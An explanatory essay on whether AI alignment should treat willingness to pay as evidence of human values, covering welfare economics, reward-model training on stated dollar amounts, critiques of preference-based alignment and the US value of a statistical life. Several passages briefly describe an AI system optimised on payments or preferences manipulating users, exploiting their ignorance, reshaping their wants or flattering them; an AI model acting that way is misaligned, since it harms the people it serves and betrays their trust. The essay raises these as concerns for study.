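# Should aligned AI treat willingness to pay as evidence of what people value?

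## What willingness to pay measures and how AI learns from choices

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something or avoid a loss. Economists use it to estimate demand, governments use it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost, and some AI researchers have begun to train language models on it. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value, because nobody can write down in advance everything people value. Developers therefore have their systems infer it from evidence, and some of the most plentiful evidence is what people pay or say they would pay. How far a system should trust that evidence depends on what a price measures, which economists and lawyers were debating long before language models existed.

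Willingness to accept (WTA), the counterpart of WTP, is the least money a person would take to give something up or put up with a harm. Sunstein (2025) observes in *Willingness To Pay* that markets and regulators tend to use WTP for goods people do not own and WTA for goods they do. Suppose a factory pollutes a lake. An economist asks the residents what they would pay for clean water if they have no right to it, and what they would take to give it up if they do.

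An observer can infer either amount from what people choose (revealed preference) or from their answers to hypothetical questions (stated preference). Someone who buys a $60 smoke alarm has a WTP of at least $60, and someone who considers it and walks away has a WTP below $60, so a single choice gives only a bound. A hypothetical question can give an exact figure, but the respondent loses nothing by answering inaccurately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the formal study of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function fits a finite record of purchases if and only if the purchases pass a consistency test. Roughly, the choices must not run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

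In this literature, "utility" means a number that represents a person's preference ordering, rather than pleasure. Options the person prefers get higher numbers. The ordering doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to another, since doubling every number leaves the ranking unchanged. Much of the appeal of WTP is that it seems to measure that strength.

### Why the same benefit fetches different prices

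Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, gives a definition that makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose a person has wealth w, gets utility v(w) from spending it on other things, and would gain Δu from some new good. The person's WTP is the payment m at which the utility lost on other things exactly equals the gain:

v(w) − v(w − m) = Δu

When m is small next to w, the left-hand side is close to m times v′(w). The term v′(w) is the marginal utility of money, or how much one more dollar adds to the person's wellbeing. Rearranging gives the basic relation:

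WTP ≈ Δu ÷ v′(w)

So WTP is a ratio, and it can be high because the benefit is large or because money matters little to the person paying. Economists usually assume that the marginal utility of money falls as people get richer, since people tend to meet their most pressing needs first. A common model is v(w) = ln w, which makes the marginal utility of money 1/w and WTP roughly w × Δu (exactly w × (1 − e^−Δu)). Someone with $20,000 would then pay about $199 for a good that adds 0.01 units of utility, and someone with $200,000 would pay about $1,990 for the same gain in utility. Under the same model, their WTA is about $201 and $2,010, although the gaps that researchers measure between WTP and WTA are often far larger.

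For any one person at any one time, w is fixed, so a higher WTP can only come from a higher Δu. If the person with $20,000 would pay $199 for one good and $80 for another, the first adds more utility. This requires only that the person prefers more money to less, not that utility is logarithmic. Between people, w also varies, so the same WTP can reflect different gains in utility. A bid of $1,990 could come from someone with $200,000 who would gain 0.01 units, or from someone with $20,000 who would gain about 0.105. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) builds its model on this problem, with a planner who observes each buyer's WTP but cannot separate the buyer's taste from their income.

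*Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) predicts that the relationship between WTP and wealth differs by market. In housing and education, the people with the highest WTP for quality tend to be better off. In childcare and disability care, they tend to be worse off, because need drives what they will pay. If so, a planner can't apply one standard discount to high WTP across all markets.

To show how large the distortion can be, Bar-Gill compares an American at the 70th percentile of wealth (about $280,000) with one at the 30th (about $19,000). A government must choose between a project that helps the first and a project that helps the second, with general taxes covering the cost. If it decides by WTP, it can pick the richer person's project even when the poorer person would gain about 14 times as much from the other. For the largest projects, the ratio reaches 200. The direction of the distortion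 seems much more certain than its size, because these figures depend on the logarithmic curve, which Bar-Gill uses for illustration and does not set out to defend. They also depend on current net worth, which leaves out future earnings, so they probably overstate the gap for young people with decent salaries.

### Who pays makes a difference

A poor person's low WTP is not necessarily a mistake. In *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, Sunstein (2007) imagines two people. Jones is rich, already owns a good television and would pay $1,000 for another. Smith is poor, has no television and would pay $75. Smith would enjoy the television far more, but would be worse off if forced to buy it for $100, because Smith has better uses for the money. Sunstein concludes that when informed people pay for what they get, officials should respect their WTP, and that the remedy for poverty is to give people more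 resources, not to make them buy things.

Willingness to pay can mislead when somebody else pays. Jenkins, who is poor and disabled, would pay only $20 for a workplace accommodation that costs an employer $150. Measured in dollars, the accommodation isn't worth providing, although Jenkins would gain far more well-being from it than the employer would lose.

*Wasting Away in Paretoville* (Heinzerling, 2007) is a reply to Sunstein, named after the imaginary town of equal incomes in which he first sets out the argument. It objects that once the town has rich and poor residents, willingness to pay (WTP) becomes ability to pay. This is correct as a description, and Sunstein's article draws the same distinction a few pages after introducing the town. Whether it is an objection depends on the decision being made. Bar-Gill's analysis, which is close to Sunstein's position, finds that a person's own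 WTP is highly informative about policies that the person will pay for, and much less informative about policies that others will pay for. An AI assistant spending Smith's money should therefore take the $75 seriously, but a system allocating scarce appointments between Smith and Jones should not conclude from $75 and $1,000 that Jones needs one more.

### The assumption that hides the problem

Many economic models avoid the issue by assuming quasi-linear utility, which means that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have. In the notation above, v(w) is w, the marginal utility of money is 1, and WTP equals Δu exactly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), who trained language models on WTP answers in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, adopt this assumption in a footnote and keep it throughout.

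Quasi-linearity is a good approximation for one person and small sums, since spending $5 barely changes what the next $5 is worth. Strictly speaking, it is not enough to justify adding up WTP across people. It lets an analyst express each person's gains in that person's dollars, but it does not establish that a dollar does as much for one person as for another. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that even with quasi-linear utility, a planner still has to choose a weight for each type of person. The ratio of two weights is the most money the planner would take from one to give the other a dollar. Adding up raw WTP amounts to setting every such ratio to one. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation, says standard benefit-cost analysis rests on this ethical judgement. Some analysts prefer distributional weights, which count a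 poorer person's dollar for more.

### How AI systems learn from choices

Value learning means using human behaviour or feedback to infer the objective that an AI system should pursue. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, and the system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed reversing this process by observing what people do and then searching for a reward that would make their behaviour sensible.

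Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is close to what economists had been doing for years with sequences of choices such as when to replace an engine. Both fields commonly use the same formula for the probability that a person in situation s takes action a:

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s,b)/σ) over every available action b

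Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action, including its later consequences, and σ sets how noisy the choices look to an observer. The analyst looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent. On a network with toll roads, the trade-off such a model finds between minutes and dollars would be the driver's WTP for time. A system can therefore learn WTP without asking drivers about it.

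The method's weakness is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A driver who always avoids a certain bridge may dislike the toll or may be afraid of heights. Both explanations predict the same route until the city abolishes the toll, when only the first predicts that the driver will start using the bridge. Rawat and Rust recount in their survey how economists and computer scientists proved general versions of this point from the 1990s on. They also describe a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an analyst can determine the reward up to a constant by observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments. A record of past purchases in one market often lacks that variation.

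Language models mostly learn from feedback instead. Human annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), developers still typically fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

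P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73 percent, a lead of 2.2 to 90 percent and a lead of 4.6 to 99 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Partly for this reason, Rawat cautions that optimising a learned reward is not by itself an analysis of anyone's welfare.

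The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores depends on how often annotators prefer one response to the other, which may be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly every annotator would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so both corrections produce a similarly large gap in score.

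A reward model usually pools the choices of many annotators into one score for each answer, and when they disagree, the fitting procedure settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody may have consciously picked. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70 percent, so B gets the top score although most annotators prefer A.

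Reasonable people can defend the Borda count, which tends to favour answers that few people object to. A pairwise choice carries the same weight whether the annotator is rich or poor, and whether they care a great deal or hardly at all. Asking annotators how much they would pay captures how strongly they feel, but their answers also depend on how wealthy they are.

### Three claims that need separate support

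Arguments about WTP in AI tend to run together three claims:

- WTP is evidence about one person's preferences.
- WTP is a fair unit for adding up many people's preferences.
- WTP is a safe objective for a system to optimise.

The claim about evidence is the most modest, but it still needs qualifying. Sunstein (2026), in *Miswanting*, holds that WTP is in general a reasonable measure of what a good is worth to a person, but that people often want things that will not help them and fail to want things that would. The 2007 article has an example of each. Wilson, who is wealthy, would pay $1,000,000 for a summer home in Aspen but would not enjoy it. Andrews, who is poor, will not pay $600 for health insurance that would greatly improve Andrews's life. People may also have adapted to deprivation, so that those who have always breathed dirty air offer little for clean air. WTP is still evidence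 in these cases, though fallible. An assistant can learn from Andrews's refusal to pay $600, and can give it less weight if it has good reason to think that Andrews has misjudged the benefits. Such a reason is hard to establish, and Sunstein concedes that planners may often lack one.

The claim about adding up can fail even when the evidence about each individual is flawless. The essay *Issues with using willingness to pay as a primary tool* imagines a billionaire who buys every ticket to a football final to watch it in an empty stadium. The purchase is excellent evidence that the billionaire wants the stadium empty, but no evidence that the fans would have gained less from being there.

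When a system is trained hard to maximise a measure of value, a small error in the measure can become a large change in behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard training step, whose ideal result multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If one answer scores 0.1 too high, its odds against an equally good rival rise by about 11 percent when β is 1, and by a factor of about 148 when β is 50. A system rewarded by what people pay can also earn more either by serving them better or by exploiting their ignorance and impulses. Sunstein gives the example of hidden fees, which can be immensely profitable because attention is limited. Equal incomes would not solve this problem, since people with equal wealth can still fall for a hidden fee.

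A person can therefore accept the claim about evidence and reject the other two without contradiction. Suppose that Smith would pay $75 for a television and $30 for a radio. An assistant can reasonably infer that Smith would benefit more from the television. It need not infer that Jones, who would pay $1,000 for a television, would benefit more from one than Smith would, or count talking Smith up to $150 as a success. The inference about Smith relies only on Smith's wealth being the same in both comparisons. The comparison with Jones also requires a view on what a dollar is worth to each of them. Treating the $150 as a success requires that Smith's offers still reflect Smith's benefit while the assistant is trying to raise them. No record of Smith's past purchases can settle either point.

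## Training a language model on willingness to pay

In August 2025 Whitfill and Slocum made one small change to the usual way of training a language model on human feedback. Labellers still read two answers to a prompt and picked the better one, but they also wrote down the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The amount is meant to measure how much each improvement matters, which the choices alone do not record.

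### What a record of wins leaves out

A developer choosing between two models will usually find that they differ on many prompts, so it needs to know whether doing better on one prompt makes up for doing worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model if its only data are judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The case for also collecting willingness to pay starts from this result.

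The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about a drug dose and the other asks for a covering letter. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better letter. A developer that runs a health service values the better dose answer at 10 and the better letter at 1, so it prefers Model 1. Another developer runs a recruitment site and values the better dose answer at 1 and the better letter at 10, so it prefers Model 2. The developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they would produce the same dataset however many comparisons they made. Given the same data and the same two models, an algorithm must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model it doesn't prefer.

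Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The average fit to human choices improved, but on 27 percent of the examples it was worse than at the start. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to prove a similar impossibility result. It shows that training only on comparisons can leave a model well short of the best one available, even with unlimited noiseless data and computing power.

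The two-prompt proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If someone asked the two developers whether they would rather have the better dose answer or the better letter, their replies would differ, even though the question involves no amounts. So the missing information is how prompts compare with one another. Money is a convenient way to supply it, because one figure per improvement puts all the improvements on a single scale, and nobody could compare every pair among thousands. There are other ways, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest trying choices between lotteries.

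### From dollar amounts to a trained model

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to answer y on prompt x, and w for what a labeller would pay to get answer y′ instead of y. Training looks for the scores that make the following sum, taken over all the judgements, as small as possible:

sum of ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

Suppose a labeller would pay $6 and the current scores are 3 for the better answer and 1 for the worse one. The gap is 2, so the squared error is 16, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap is close to 6. If the labeller would pay only 10 cents, a gap of 2 is too wide, and training pulls the scores together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single recorded win would widen the gap in both cases.

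In their language model experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used a version of DPO with the same squared error. It trains the model until the odds of producing the better answer rather than the worse one have risen by a factor of exp(β × w), where β again sets how strongly training favours high scores. Training therefore has to change the model much more for a fix worth $5 than for one worth $1.

They also prove that, with enough data to cover every prompt and every pair of answers, reward-model training on WTP always finds the developer's preferred model. The guarantee holds only if the value of several improvements together equals the sum of their separate values. This condition fails for a developer that wants to promise its model never gives a dangerous dose, because removing the last such error would be worth far more than removing the first.

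The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, holds over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had done similar work before. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a public dataset that Anthropic released. Labellers took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer on each judgement when they had to give an amount. One entry was 6.34 for replacing a bare spreadsheet error message with a proper explanation of data structures, and another was 0.13 for a slightly fuller and more formal account of the term "nuclear family". The final dataset combines amounts of money with figures that aren't money, because in part of the work the labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement set at 1.

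### How well it worked

The most informative experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. Each method was then used to pick a model from the labellers' answers about the separate prompts. Over 401 cases, WTP picked the preferred model 90.27 percent of the time, and plain comparisons did so 83.29 percent of the time. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where WTP was right 91.67 percent of the time and comparisons 33.33 percent. These last two percentages add up to more than 100 because either pick counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. They imply 12 ties, and WTP was right in 32 of the other 36 cases.

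This result is decent evidence that the stated amounts carry information about the strength of preferences. The result probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded the one that looked promising.

A simulation roughly indicates how much perfect information about the strength of preferences would help. An existing reward model stood in for the human and labelled each pair of answers with the exact difference between their scores. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, reached a 50 percent higher average reward when trained on those differences than when trained only on which answer scored higher. Human estimates are much noisier, so the gain from using them would probably be smaller.

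The same model then trained on the real judgements, with more modest results:

| Measure | Comparisons only | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the labeller's WTP | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
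| Same, only where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests | 3.8% | 5.9% |

An accuracy of 51 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers, and training on WTP hardly improved overall accuracy. It seems to have shifted what the model learned from small improvements toward large ones, as intended. The WTP-weighted row favors the method because it scores the model on the quantity used to train it. Claude's importance ratings provide a more independent test, and the gain on them is three points. The trained model won about 55 percent more often on Arena-Hard, but its win rate before training was very low.

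The worse result on style is consistent with the same explanation, if one accepts that style matters less. But it may mean very little, because the difference could be a single answer. Six and five correct answers out of nine would give 66.7% and 55.6%, and Whitfill and Slocum report neither the number of style cases nor error margins for these results.

The size of the benefit also depends on a setting that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With the penalty at 0.1, the value used in the table, the gain in overall accuracy was half a percentage point. At 0.01 it was 15 points (65 percent against 50). At 0.25 there was no gain, and both methods fell to 34 percent, which is worse than chance. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, as one would expect if training had changed the model's priorities.

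### What the amounts stand for

Labellers said how much they would pay but never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds stated and real payments to be broadly similar, though economists have long argued over this. If labellers exaggerated every amount by the same proportion, the ranking of models would not change. It could change if they exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement than for others, for instance by naming generous sums for fixes that sound responsible.

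Quasi-linear utility may be a fair approximation for a single judgement of a few dollars, but it looks less reasonable for the whole dataset. Five labellers produced over 25,000 judgements, or about 5,000 each. At an average of $2, each labeller would have promised around $10,000 while earning about $15 an hour. Each amount can only be read as what a labeller would pay for one improvement if it were the only one on offer. That may be enough to rank improvements, although someone dividing a fixed sum among all of them would have to think harder about which ones were worth paying for.

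The third assumption concerns whose preference the model should satisfy. Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that the target is the developer's preference, and that they therefore don't have to add up preferences across people. This is a legitimate way to set up the theorem, but it doesn't quite match the data. The instructions asked labellers what they themselves would be happy to spend. Labellers also earned bonuses for accuracy "as measured by congruence", which seems to reward guessing what colleagues would answer. On a small shared sample, labellers agreed about 67 percent of the time. The figures therefore mix what labellers personally value with their guesses at a common standard, and a developer would have to decide whether this mixture is close enough to what it wants.

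### Dividing by each labeller's spread

Some labellers name bigger sums than others. To put the values on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. They justify this with another theorem, that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves a preference between models unchanged. This is true of one person's scores, but dividing several people's scores by different numbers changes how much each person counts.

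Suppose labeller A would pay $10 for a fix to a legal answer and $2 for a fix to a recipe, while B would pay $1 and $5. A's values average $6 with a standard deviation of $4, and B's average $3 with a standard deviation of $2.

| | Legal fix | Recipe fix |
|---|---|---|
| A's WTP | $10 | $2 |
| B's WTP | $1 | $5 |
| Raw total | $11 | $7 |
| A's WTP ÷ 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B's WTP ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Normalised total | 3 | 3 |

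The legal fix has the higher raw sum, 11 to 7, but the normalised sums tie. Which result is right depends on why A's amounts are larger. If A is twice as rich as B, a dollar does half as much for A under the logarithmic model, so the two care equally strongly about opposite things and the tie is correct. If they are equally rich but A is facing eviction, A's $10 reflects higher stakes, and normalising wrongly removes that difference.

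Dividing each person's WTP by its standard deviation removes the effect of wealth, but also removes differences in how much people have at stake. With small payments and logarithmic utility, a person's WTP is their wealth times the gain in utility, w × Δu, and its standard deviation is w × (standard deviation of Δu). Wealth cancels in the ratio, as one would want, but this leaves Δu divided by its own standard deviation. Someone with a lot at stake in the chatbot's answers therefore has the same influence as someone who uses it for amusement. Relative values within one person's list don't change, so A's legal fix still counts five times as much as A's recipe.

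No formula that uses only the amounts can distinguish a rich A from an A facing eviction, because both report identical figures. The two-prompt argument applies here too, with labellers in place of prompts. An analyst would need outside information, such as A's income, to remove the effect of wealth while keeping the effect of the stakes. Whitfill and Slocum reassure readers that the normalised values form a smooth curve with a single peak, but this doesn't help separate the two cases, because the normalised figures would be the same in both.

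This is of little concern if the developer uses labellers only to measure its own preference. Differences in their wealth and personal stakes are then noise, and dividing each labeller's amounts by their spread is a sensible correction for people who use the scale differently. It becomes a concern if a company collects amounts from its users and treats the result as what they want. Giving each user equal influence is a defensible rule, but the company should recognise that it is making a decision about fairness.

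### Whether preferences are the right target

Another criticism is that measuring preferences more precisely solves the wrong problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether an AI system should align with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or moral values. He finds revealed preferences a poor target, partly because people can misjudge what is good for them and can adapt to deprivation, as Sunstein also argues. People also have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. Better information doesn't fix this, because a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt someone.

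Learning the strength of such preferences can make matters worse. If a neighbour would pay $500 to stop the couple next door from living together, a system that accurately measures the strength of that preference will give it more weight than one that counts everyone's preferences equally. Gabriel adds that markets fail to capture the value of many things, including friendship and justice, or price them in distorted ways. Because people will go on disagreeing about morality, Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process instead.

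*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the critique. It calls the prevailing approach "preferentist" and argues that preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons and values, and sometimes the values don't settle which option to prefer. The paper's example is a person choosing between a democratic country, where they would be at severe risk of poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to say how much better one option is. If a form asks them for a dollar amount, they will enter one anyway, and training will treat it like any other. The paper accepts that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are used to trading quality against cost. Much of what people ask chatbots is probably like this, though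 medical and legal questions often aren't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than report their own wants. This is a particular problem for WTP, because asking what annotators would pay replaces that question with a different one. A healthy annotator might offer very little for a correct answer about a rare disease while judging it much more helpful than an incorrect one. The researchers argue that the proper target is the norms of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate among themselves. Preferences remain useful as information about those norms.

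Work published in 2026 suggests the critique has changed practice little. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent relied on maximising utility. They chose the papers by following citations to four well-known works on training from human feedback, so heavy reliance on preferences was to be expected. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, which gave the field little time to respond to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The 79 percent figure is more informative, although the reviewers agreed on that question only about three-quarters of the time.

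*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some respondents meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain that pairwise comparisons show neither how strong a preference is nor the reason for it. WTP shows only the strength, so two labellers could each offer $5 for a more truthful answer and be asking for incompatible things.

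Annotators may also have no definite preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that their responses range from strong evidence of a stable preference to no evidence of any preference, and that researchers lack tools to tell these cases apart. A dollar amount looks equally exact whether or not it reflects a stable preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system can score well by changing what they want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users may prefer flattery to truth, and presumably some would pay for it.

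The critics do not agree on a remedy. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, also rejects preferences as a target but questions negotiated norms, because people with harmful values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. It proposes putting a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives first, and acknowledges that this would rule out a vast range of preferences that people actually have.

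### Why the alternatives still need strength

A good reply to the critics is that their own proposals need information about the strength of people's preferences. A floor can rule out dangerous medical advice, but a developer still has to decide how to trade brevity against completeness among the remaining answers. The norms of a good assistant will also conflict, and a developer who knows only that honesty and kindness are both good cannot tell which should take priority in a particular answer.

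Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on strength of preference in some of their own examples. Where people disagree seriously about whether an output is harmful, they suggest that it may be right to put all the weight on the person with the strongest objection, which requires some measure of how strong objections are. In a footnote, they say that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask, whereas a simple count would weigh the two equally.

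One comparison per annotator also provides too little information for anyone who cares about equality. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. If each annotator makes only one comparison, though, each answer wins half the time whether people are indifferent between the two or evenly divided into groups with strong opposing preferences.

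The reply has limits, because some protections work without any measure of how strong people's preferences are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention giving copyright holders a veto over a model that reproduces their stories, and a veto holds however much other people would enjoy the stories. More importantly, strength can be measured without dollars. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from how long people take to choose, and in tests where the true differences in utility were known, it recovered them better than Bradley–Terry did. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, even two plain comparisons per annotator can reveal enough about the mix of preferences in a population to pursue egalitarian aims.

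Whitfill and Slocum fairly object that a rating of 5 out of 5 does not mean five times as much as a rating of 1, whereas $5 is five times $1. Response times presumably also vary with reading speed and answer length. But neither graded labels nor response times are limited by what a person can afford.

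## Putting a price on lives in US regulation

US regulators had to measure the strength of people's preferences long before AI developers did. A limit on soot from power plants raises electricity bills and prevents some early deaths, so an agency must compare the two to decide how strict the limit should be. For over four decades, agencies have made such comparisons in dollars, using what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Their experience shows the effects of adding up willingness to pay across a country with very unequal incomes and, since January 2026, the effects of an agency no longer pricing one of the main benefits.

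### How small risks become a $10 million figure

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). An analyst can get the same figure from one person by dividing the payment by the change in risk: $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

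Nobody in this example has agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would refuse any sum. The White House Office of Management and Budget warned in *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis, that the value of a statistical life covers only small risks and does not apply to an identifiable person. The office put the central values that agencies typically used in 2022 at $10 million to $12 million.

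The VSL is a ratio of the same kind as any other WTP. If a person gains L units of utility from surviving rather than dying, then cutting the risk of death by a small amount p is worth p × L in utility. Dividing by the marginal utility of money gives a WTP of about p × L ÷ v′(w), and dividing that by p gives

VSL ≈ L ÷ v′(w)

A rich person's VSL therefore tends to be higher than a poor person's, even if both value survival equally. Federal agencies avoid this by applying one average figure to people of all incomes.

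Most of the evidence for the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from wages. Economists compare workers with similar skills and experience whose jobs carry different risks of death. If the riskier jobs pay $1,200 a year more for an extra annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the implied VSL is $12 million. Strictly, this is willingness to accept, since the workers take money to bear a risk. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also cites purchases of safer cars and bike helmets, and structured surveys that ask people directly.

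An agency then multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its standard for fine particles (PM2.5) and estimated that in 2032 this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits. Those benefits come to roughly $10 million per death prevented, so the VSL largely determines the result.

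Wage data leave out many of the people these rules protect. Children and retired people have no wages to study, and OMB warned that the extra pay workers demand for hazardous jobs may be a poor guide to the value of a child's health. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than others do, or be unaware of how large the risk is. Surveys can reach a wider population, but the answers are hypothetical, and researchers may be more likely to publish the results they expected. The $10 million figure is best read as an average for fairly healthy adults facing small risks, with a wide margin of error.

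### The case for doing it this way

Adding up gains and losses in dollars means applying the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. For example, a rule that is worth $300 to some people and costs others $200 passes.

One good argument for the test is that willingness to pay respects the trade-offs people make for themselves. Before agencies adopted the value of a statistical life, they valued a life by the future earnings lost when someone died, so a retired person's life was worth almost nothing. What people will pay for safety also reflects the pain and fear they want to avoid, and everything besides income that they would lose by dying.

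Another argument is that agencies set a price on life whether they calculate one or not. Suppose an agency rejects a rule that would save one life for $5 million and adopts another that saves one life for $50 million. If it could find ten rules like the first, the same $50 million would save ten people. A written VSL makes such choices visible. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the federal system for pricing health risks, studied 150 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They found that political pressure and media attention had shaped EPA's choices, and that choosing cleanups by a benefit-cost test would have cost less and protected more people, especially minorities in densely populated areas near the sites.

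In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the argument that is hardest to answer. They argued that governments should redistribute income to the poor through taxes and transfers, and choose legal rules for efficiency alone. Any redistribution weakens the incentive to earn, because people who earn more keep less of the gain. A rule that favours the poor has this effect too, and if it fails the Kaldor–Hicks test, it also wastes resources. A tax could move the same amount of money with the same effect on work but without that waste. In principle, then, everyone could be better off with the efficient rule and a more generous tax system.

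Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, shows how a rule can act like a tax without mentioning income. Cutting ground-level ozone may help poorer people most, because richer people are more likely to have central air conditioning and can keep their windows shut in summer. Cleaner air makes a higher income slightly less useful, since people need less money to protect themselves. Hemel contrasts this with a rule requiring more legroom on aeroplanes. That rule would benefit tall people, who earn more on average, but it would not affect anyone's incentive to work, because earning more doesn't make people taller.

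The economics here seems sound, but the conclusion depends on a legislature that adjusts taxes to make up for what efficient rules do to the poor. If it does not, the losers go uncompensated, even though somebody could have compensated them. Gains and losses are also less likely to even out across rules when people lose because of a low WTP, since their income will still be low when the next rule is decided.

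### Whether wealth is worth maximising

Most economists treat total WTP as a rough measure of wellbeing. In the late 1970s Richard Posner, a legal scholar who later became a judge, went further and proposed wealth maximisation as an ethical standard for the law. He defined wealth as the value of everything in society, with each thing valued at the higher of what its owner would demand for it and what someone else would pay.

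Posner accepted what this implies. Suppose a poor family wants a scarce, expensive growth hormone for a child who will otherwise be a dwarf, but cannot afford it. A rich family buys it to add a few inches to a child of normal height. In Posner's sense, the hormone is worth more to the rich family, because value depends on willingness to pay and the poor family has little money to offer.

Ronald Dworkin replied in 1980 that wealth in this sense is not a value at all. In his example, Derek is poor and would sell a book for $2, and Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it. An official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment. This raises social wealth by $1, but Dworkin argues that it does not make the world better in any respect, even one outweighed by the injustice to Derek. If Derek is sick and loves the book while Amartya barely wants it, the transfer also lowers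 total happiness.

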